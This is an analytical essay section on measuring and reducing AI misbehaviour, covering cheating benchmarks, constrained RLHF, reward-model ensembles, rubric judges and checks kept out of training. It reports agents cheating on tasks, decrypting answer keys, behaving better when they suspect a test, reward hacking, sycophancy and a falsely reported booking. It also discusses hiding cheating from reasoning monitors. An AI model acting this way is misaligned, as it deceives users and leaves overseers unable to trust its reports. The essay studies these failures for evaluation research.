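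### What the average leaves out

CheatBench's overall score weights its ten categories equally. The ranking depends on these weights, which aren't based on how often the situations arise or how much harm they do. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are almost level overall, but Fable would average 41% and Astra 53% without the drawing contest, and Fable would average 46% and Astra 42% without the simple computation tasks. More than half of Opus 5.5's score comes from mathematical research, where agents could open an archive that supposedly contained a proof of the problem they had been given.

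Capability indices also depend on their weights, but the weights matter less when scores on all the tests rise and fall together. In a principal component analysis of CheatBench's nine agents and ten categories, the first component explains about half of the variation, compared with 75–80% for capability tests. That share probably overstates how closely the categories are related, because with only nine agents, the first component would explain about a third of the variation by chance even if the ten categories were unrelated. The capability studies also covered a wider range of models, which tends to enlarge the first component. Still, there is at best a moderate general tendency to cheat, and a buyer who wants an agent for client documents would learn more from the score in that category than from the average.

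Sampling error is a smaller problem, but it still matters. Most categories have around 20 to 40 episodes for each agent, so a category rate near 50% has a standard error of about 8 to 11 points, and the overall average has a standard error of up to 3.5 points. The gap between Fable and Astra is much smaller than that. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported the first results in September, with Astra as the least dishonest model at 48.2%. Astra's score barely changed in the later table, but the model dropped to fourth, behind the newly added Opus 5.5 and two others.

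The software around the model also matters, as it does for capability. When Phan and colleagues replaced Meta's own harness with a general one, Muse Spark's average rose from 42% to 97%. GPT-6 Astra's average fell only from 52% to 49%, but it fell from 90% to 50% in mathematics and rose from 25% to 58% in board games.

Cheating is only one part of alignment, and a model can do well on one part and badly on another. The tracker also tests *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two Gemini 4 models did best on this test, with attacks compromising them about 2% of the time, though Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had one of the worst rates of reward hacking. Opus 5.5 shows a sharper contrast within one model. It had the lowest score on CheatBench,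 but Anthropic found that as an agent, without the extra safeguards used in the finished product, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Averaging those two results would hide the difference between them.

### Rare failures

An average treats every failure as equally bad. Suppose one model peeks at an answer key in 10% of its tasks and does nothing worse. A second model peeks in 1%, but once in 10,000 tasks it attacks an outside company. If the attack does 100,000 times as much harm as a peek, the second model does about 100 times as much harm per task, though its cheating rate is a tenth as high.

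A benchmark of ordinary size will usually miss the attack. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in N runs, a tester needs about 3N runs without a failure. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents serious enough to disclose, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a benchmark with 250 episodes, about the size of CheatBench for one agent, would have a 0.5% chance of including such an incident.

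Even with that many transcripts, the search missed a fourth incident, which was in a set of transcripts where the model also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. The company needed to know what the model had done in each incident and how it got the chance, and it would have learned very little about either from the number of incidents per transcript.

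### Tests that models recognise

Capability tests have one advantage over alignment tests. A model can't solve a problem just because it knows it is being tested, but it may be able to behave well whenever it suspects that someone is watching. It can still look up the answers to a capability test, though. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes a model that identified the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the solutions.

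A model might cheat in 1% of the cases it recognises as tests and in 20% of all others. If it recognised 80% of the tests, its measured cheating rate would be 4.8%, but its rate in ordinary use would be 20%. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

Current models don't fit this picture neatly. In CheatBench, agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated in 75% of episodes, while the others cheated in 62%. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an agent that searches harder is more likely both to suspect a trap and to cheat. Forkast describes an assessment by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In about 70% of the samples where the model tried to game the evaluation, it was entirely wrong about what was being measured. A model that misunderstands a test may behave worse than usual as well as better.

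These findings rest on what models write down, and Forkast's account suggests that a model can learn not to write down its awareness. If so, the comparison in CheatBench puts some suspicious agents in the wrong group. Phan and colleagues rightly say that a low score on their benchmark means only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

### Working against a measurement of one failure

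In August 2026 Anthropic published evidence that measurements can nevertheless guide alignment work. Automated researchers, which are AI agents assigned to alignment problems, used measurements of ten specified failures to find ways to reduce them. This counts against the view that alignment is too vague to optimise. If a developer can specify exactly what a model should stop doing and can detect it reliably, an agent can try different remedies and keep those that make the behaviour less frequent, much as engineers use capability scores to decide which changes to keep.

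The same procedure can be gamed at two levels. An automated researcher that tries a hundred remedies and keeps the best has selected partly for luck, and it may also find a change that teaches the model to behave well on the test cases without removing the underlying habit. The reductions are therefore convincing to the extent that they hold on cases the researchers could not score against during the work, and that other behaviour did not get worse in exchange. The method also requires somebody to identify the failure first, so it helps least with failures that nobody has yet thought to measure.

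Opus 5.5 offers a partial outside check on this kind of progress, though nothing links its improvement to that study. It scored low on CheatBench, which another organisation wrote and published only in the month of the model's release, so Anthropic is unlikely to have tuned the model to those particular tasks. The drop from Opus 5 was large and covered most categories, but not refusing malicious requests.

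## Several measures, fixed limits and checks kept out of training

A developer who distrusts a single score can add a second one, but training and selection still need a rule for which model counts as better. The usual rule is a weighted sum of the scores, which is again a single metric, with the weights as part of its definition.

### What the weights decide

Suppose model A scores 80 for helpfulness and 70 for accuracy, while model B scores 70 for helpfulness and 81 for accuracy. With equal weights, A gets 75.0 and B gets 75.5, so B wins. If the weight on helpfulness rises from 50% to 55%, A gets 75.5 and B gets 74.95, so A wins. The choice between 50% and 55% decides which model the team releases, and few teams could explain why they chose one over the other.

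The effect of each weight also depends on how widely the scores vary. If the candidates differ by 40 points in helpfulness and by 4 in accuracy, equal weights make the choice depend almost entirely on helpfulness.

A model optimised against a weighted sum can raise its total through bad trades, gaining on one measure while getting worse on another. If flattery raises the helpfulness score by 20 points and lowers accuracy by 5, a sum that gives each a weight of one half rises by 7.5 points. OpenAI's reward for GPT-4o in April 2025 was a mix of this kind.

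Some sensible compromises won't get the highest total under any choice of weights. Model C scores 74 on both qualities, so its total is always 74, while the better of A and B always gets at least 75.2. But C is the only one of the three that scores at least 73 on both. A team that needs at least 73 on both should set that minimum directly as a limit.

### Limits in place of weights

With finished models this is easy: the team discards every model below the limit and takes the most helpful of the rest. In training, the limit has to enter the reward. The standard tool is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight that the algorithm adjusts as it goes. To hold accuracy at 73 or above, training alternates between two steps. It updates the model to raise

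helpfulness + μ × (accuracy − 73)

and then updates the multiplier μ by

μ ← max(0, μ + η × (73 − accuracy))

where η sets the size of the step. With μ = 1 and η = 0.1, an accuracy of 70 raises μ to 1.3. If accuracy then reaches 72, μ goes up to 1.4, and if it reaches 75, μ drops to 1.2. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this as the standard update and gives each limit its own multiplier. At any one moment the model is still training on a weighted sum. But the developers choose a limit, which they can discuss in terms of the product, and the algorithm looks for the weight.

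*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to helpfulness and harm in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harm, and also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. A reward model learned the helpfulness rankings. A *cost model* learned the harm rankings and the safety labels together, so that a cost above zero indicates a harmful answer. Training then raised the reward while holding the average cost below a limit.

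Over three rounds of training that started from the small open model Alpaca-7B, the share of answers that raters marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and raters found the final model much more helpful. From the second round, the team also searched for prompts that drew out harmful answers and added them to the training, so the constraint alone doesn't explain these improvements.

A more direct test compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge. This is a little surprising, because in idealised KL-penalised training a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value would produce the same model. The multiplier may help mostly by finding a good weight without a long search, and the seven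 widely spaced values may not have included one.

Raters also agreed with one another more often when asked about helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67%) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%).

Because the limit applies to the average cost, a model can meet it while still giving some harmful answers. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to be harmless, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and constrained the average instead. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. They could tighten the limit to leave a margin, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method still doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets the constraint, and proposes a version that meets it with high confidence. Even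 that guarantee would cover only the cost model's scores. In the three rounds of *Safe RLHF*, the cost models correctly classified 85% to 96% of test answers as safe or unsafe, and training can exploit the remaining errors, as it can with any other proxy.

Developers can also limit the score they are maximising. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied rewards that combine several reward models, each of which stops being useful above some score. They used constraints to keep each model within its useful range, with the constraints' multipliers serving as the models' weights. The thresholds depend on how strongly the reward models correlate, so a threshold found by testing one model alone may not hold in the mixture. The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived is a similar kind of limit, which stops sycophancy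 from rising above its starting level.

### Ensembles of reward models

A reward model's score for an unusual answer is partly a guess, and separately trained models give it different scores. Developers can train several models on the same comparisons, each from a different random start, and combine their scores. If three models score answer X at 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8, and answer Y at 5.0, 1.5 and 1.0, then Y wins on the mean score (2.5 to 2.0) but X wins on the lowest score (1.8 to 1.0). Using the lowest score is more cautious, because one model's mistakenly high score is no longer enough to rank an answer first.

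Thomas Coste and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model in place of people. Cautious ways of combining the scores removed nearly all of the overoptimisation under best-of-n. They also reduced it under reinforcement learning, where adding a small KL penalty prevented the rest.

Later that year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, because the members often make the same mistakes. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but all members still shared some errors.

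Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. If each member's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors correlate at ρ, the error of the mean of k members has a variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

Averaging the scores of five ensemble members with independent errors cuts the error variance to 0.2 times that of a single member. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6, and adding more members never brings it below 0.5. Taking the lowest score instead of the average doesn't help if every member overrates long answers. An ensemble therefore reduces noise well but does little to correct a bias in the comparisons themselves, such as raters' preference for answers that agree with them.

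*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tries to correct overrated answers using a single reward model. The method samples several answers, selects those the reward model scores highly, and trains the reward model to score them lower while still fitting the human comparisons. An answer can then keep a high score only if the comparisons support it, so the method still relies on the comparisons as the final standard.

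### Rubrics and judge models

A *rubric* divides quality into specific criteria, and a *judge model*, a language model used as a grader, marks each one as met or not. Each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from a reference answer. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls that the answer should avoid 0.9.

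Suppose an answer to a question about chest pain tells the user to call an ambulance (essential, 1.0), uses plain language (optional, 0.3) and avoids a confident diagnosis (pitfall, 0.9), but doesn't ask how long the pain has lasted (important, 0.7). It scores (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9)/2.9, or 76%. This is still a weighted sum, but a doctor can read the criteria and object to a particular one.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark out of ten, which worked better than the fixed weights. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, this version did up to 31% better in relative terms than training on a judge's mark without a rubric. In a separate experiment, training on a mark given without a rubric or reference answer produced a HealthBench score of 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge was given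 a reference answer, 32.0% when it was given a rubric written without reference answers, and 35.9% when it was given a rubric written from reference answers. So the rubric and the expert knowledge in the reference answer each helped. A generic list of criteria used for every prompt did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards in this work and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the gain could come from the trained model learning what GPT-4o-mini accepts. The gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is less open to this objection.

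In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much undeserved credit a judge gives during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the judge, and had three leading models from different companies regrade the answers. At each checkpoint, they calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three outside models rejected.

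| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the model was mostly learning to earn credit it didn't deserve. The most common mistake was to pass an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. Judges also gave credit for claims that an answer only implied, or for covering the right general topic without making the specific point. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake in about the same proportions, but roughly a seventh as often.

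A judge that applies the rubric correctly can still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three outside models to compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against those from the untrained model. The outside models favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubric, but favoured the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

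The rubrics probably caused much of this. Like other checklists, they mostly reward an answer for what it contains, which favours length, and they include few penalties for errors or padding. The evidence for this explanation is correlational. No people took part in the comparison, so the outside models' preference for shorter answers may also have enlarged the effect.

Several projects try to make rubric rewards more robust. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prioritizes criteria that a program can check and shows the judge only the evidence needed for each criterion. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that combining answer checkers for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

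Another approach derives the rubric from known outcomes. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, studied customer-service agents whose success a program could verify. A search procedure rewrote the judge's rubric so that its verdicts better matched the verified results. On new runs, the judge with this rubric passed 6 of 52 failures, while a judge with a generic rubric passed 9. In one of the three runs that made the difference, the generic judge passed an agent that had told the customer a booking succeeded after the booking system returned an error. Three runs are not much evidence, and each judge recognised only 2 of the 10 runs that had succeeded.

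### Are prohibitions safer than preferences?

If rubrics go wrong by rewarding what an answer contains, perhaps training should concentrate on what it must not contain. Quan Cheng (2026) argues for this in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper without new experiments. Cheng's argument is that which of two answers is better depends on who is asking and why, and no finite set of comparisons captures that. Raters fall back on surface signs of quality, including agreement with the user. A prohibition such as "do not invent citations" either applies or doesn't, and someone can check it without a theory of everything people value. Each new prohibition removes some bad answers and never readmits any, so after enough of them, nearly all the remaining answers should be acceptable.

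Cheng supports this with methods that learn only from bad examples. In one of them, penalising wrong solutions to maths problems without reinforcing right ones matched standard reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence that prohibitions are easier to write, because in maths the same answer key identifies both right and wrong answers, so nobody had to list the possible errors. Cheng's other main example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against written principles. That method also uses comparisons between answers, made by a model instead of by people, so its success can't be attributed to prohibitions rather than preferences.

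The claim that prohibitions form a finite list is the most doubtful part. Mahmoud and colleagues take the opposite view, that a rubric can list the facts an answer should mention but can hardly list all the ways it could mislead, ramble or sound too sure. Prohibitions can also conflict. A doctor's assistant that must neither alarm patients nor play down symptoms has to strike a balance that depends on context, just as preferences do. Prohibitions also do little to rule out an assistant that refuses every request, since it breaks almost none of them. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define by what to avoid, and proposes prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and consistency, with preferences for the rest.

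That narrower argument fits well with constrained training. Harms that people can name and recognise make good limits, and training can still maximise helpfulness within them. *Safe RLHF* did roughly this, and its limit on harm was useful even though its 14 categories can't cover every harm.

### A check that never enters training

All the measures described so far feed into the reward, so training can learn to exploit their errors. A measure that never affects training doesn't have this problem, and it can be slower and more expensive because it doesn't have to be run on every answer.

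Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used such a check in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet costs 20 times as much per token and had no influence on training. On the medical questions, Sonnet's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. On the science questions, Sonnet's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

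The outside judge has its own biases, but Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down and couldn't make it fall while the other judge's rose. They concede that a bias that grows as the answers change could do this. They chose a judge from another company, which makes shared errors less likely. If the two judges had made the same mistakes, both curves would have kept rising.

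They also tried to prevent the decline by removing a random part of each rubric from the reward at every step, so that no single criterion counted every time. They scored all answers to the same prompt with the same reduced rubric, which kept the comparison fair. The table gives the outside judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Questions | Peak, full rubric | Steps 400–600, full rubric | Steps 400–600, about half the criteria removed |
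|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 31.2% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Randomly removing criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. On both sets of questions, training with the full rubric and stopping when the outside judge's score peaked would have produced a better model than removing half the criteria and training to the end.

Such a check doesn't always need an expensive judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks for. Within each of their four runs, this measure correlated at 0.91 or more with the outside models' score, and its best value came within 100 training steps of that score's peak. With the weak judge, the training score didn't reveal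 the peak and was still at or near its highest at the end. They ran each setting only once, so the timing may be less reliable than it looks.

The same argument applies to a model's chain of thought. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. If a grader penalised reasoning that mentioned a cheat, the model could learn to cheat without mentioning it, and monitors that read the reasoning would become much less useful. Hiding the reasoning from the graders removes this direct pressure. Some indirect pressure remains, because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answers, so training on the answers can also change the reasoning.

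A check also becomes less independent of training the more a team uses it. A team that uses a check once, to decide when to stop, barely optimises for it. But if the team redesigns its reward twenty times and keeps the design that scores best on the check, the check has become part of how the reward is chosen, and the team needs a new check.

### Testing a metric before relying on it

Before a large training run, a team can look for the point where optimizing a metric stops improving answers by over-optimizing the metric at small scale. The easiest way is best-of-n sampling with a small model. The team samples 1,024 answers to each of several hundred prompts and picks the highest-scoring answer among the first 4, 16, 64 and 256, and among all 1,024. People then compare each selected answer with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, without seeing the scores.

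Suppose people prefer the winner 61% of the time at n = 4, 67% at n = 64 and 58% at n = 1,024, while the metric rises throughout. Somewhere past n = 64, people's preference for the winner starts to fall even though its score keeps rising, and the team should stop before that point. With 400 comparisons at each level, the standard error of each percentage is about 2.5 points, so a drop from 67% to 58% is unlikely to be chance. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is 5 points and the same drop would be weak evidence of a real decline.

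The raters should also read the top answers and describe their faults, because they can't tell from the win rate alone if, for example, every winning answer opens with the same compliment. A fault that appears in a third of the top answers at n = 1,024 may be too rare to notice in ordinary answers.

Because limits found with best-of-n don't carry over to reinforcement learning, the team also needs a small training run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a procedure based on the work of Moskovitz and colleagues. The procedure is to train models to maximise the reward model's score without a KL penalty, plot the results against a stronger "gold" model, repeat this several times and use the most cautious of the turning points as the limit. Human ratings could replace the gold model.

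It is unclear how well a small test predicts a large run, but the rubric studies are fairly encouraging. Mahmoud and colleagues saw undeserved credits rise by about 25 percentage points on medical questions with models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues saw the outside score decline at all three of their model sizes. In both cases, a test on the smallest model would have exposed the weak judge. But a small model can't find exploits beyond its abilities, such as editing the software that scores it. Passing the test is therefore more reassuring when the reward is based on text than when a capable agent earns it by acting on a computer. The test also misses faults that the raters can't see.

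### What the extra measures cost

Using more measures takes more work. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that *Safe RLHF* requires training a reward model and a cost model as well as the language model, which takes a lot of memory and computing. Human ratings take days, and a team that waits for them at every decision will try fewer ideas.

Decisions also become harder to reach. If two models are equally good and five independent measures compare them, the chance that one or the other wins on all five is about 6%. Usually the results are mixed, so the team argues again about how to weight the measures, and by then everyone knows which weights favour their own model.

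With enough measures, something will always appear to have improved. Suppose a change has no effect at all, and each of ten independent measures has a 5% chance of showing a significant gain by luck. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

A team can bring this back to about 5% by using a 0.5% significance level for each measure, but it will then miss more real gains. Strict vetoes have the same problem. If a significant drop on any of ten measures blocks a release, and each measure has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team will block about 40% of harmless changes.

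Researchers can report selectively without being dishonest. Quinn and colleagues compared their judge with the generic one on overall agreement, calibration, ranking and the share of failures passed. The difference in agreement was not statistically significant and calibration was slightly worse, so they lead with the failures passed and say that the new judge passes them "roughly half as often", although the drop from 9 to 6 is a third. They do report the unfavourable results, and they have good reason to care most about failures that a judge passes. But a judge that failed every run would have passed no failures and agreed with the true outcomes 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the judge with the new rubric.

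The team can remove much of this room for choice by writing down, before it sees any results, which score it will maximise, which limits it will enforce and with what margin, and which checks it will only monitor. It can then publish every measure without deciding afterwards which one mattered. A new measure is worth adding only if a bad result would change what the team does.
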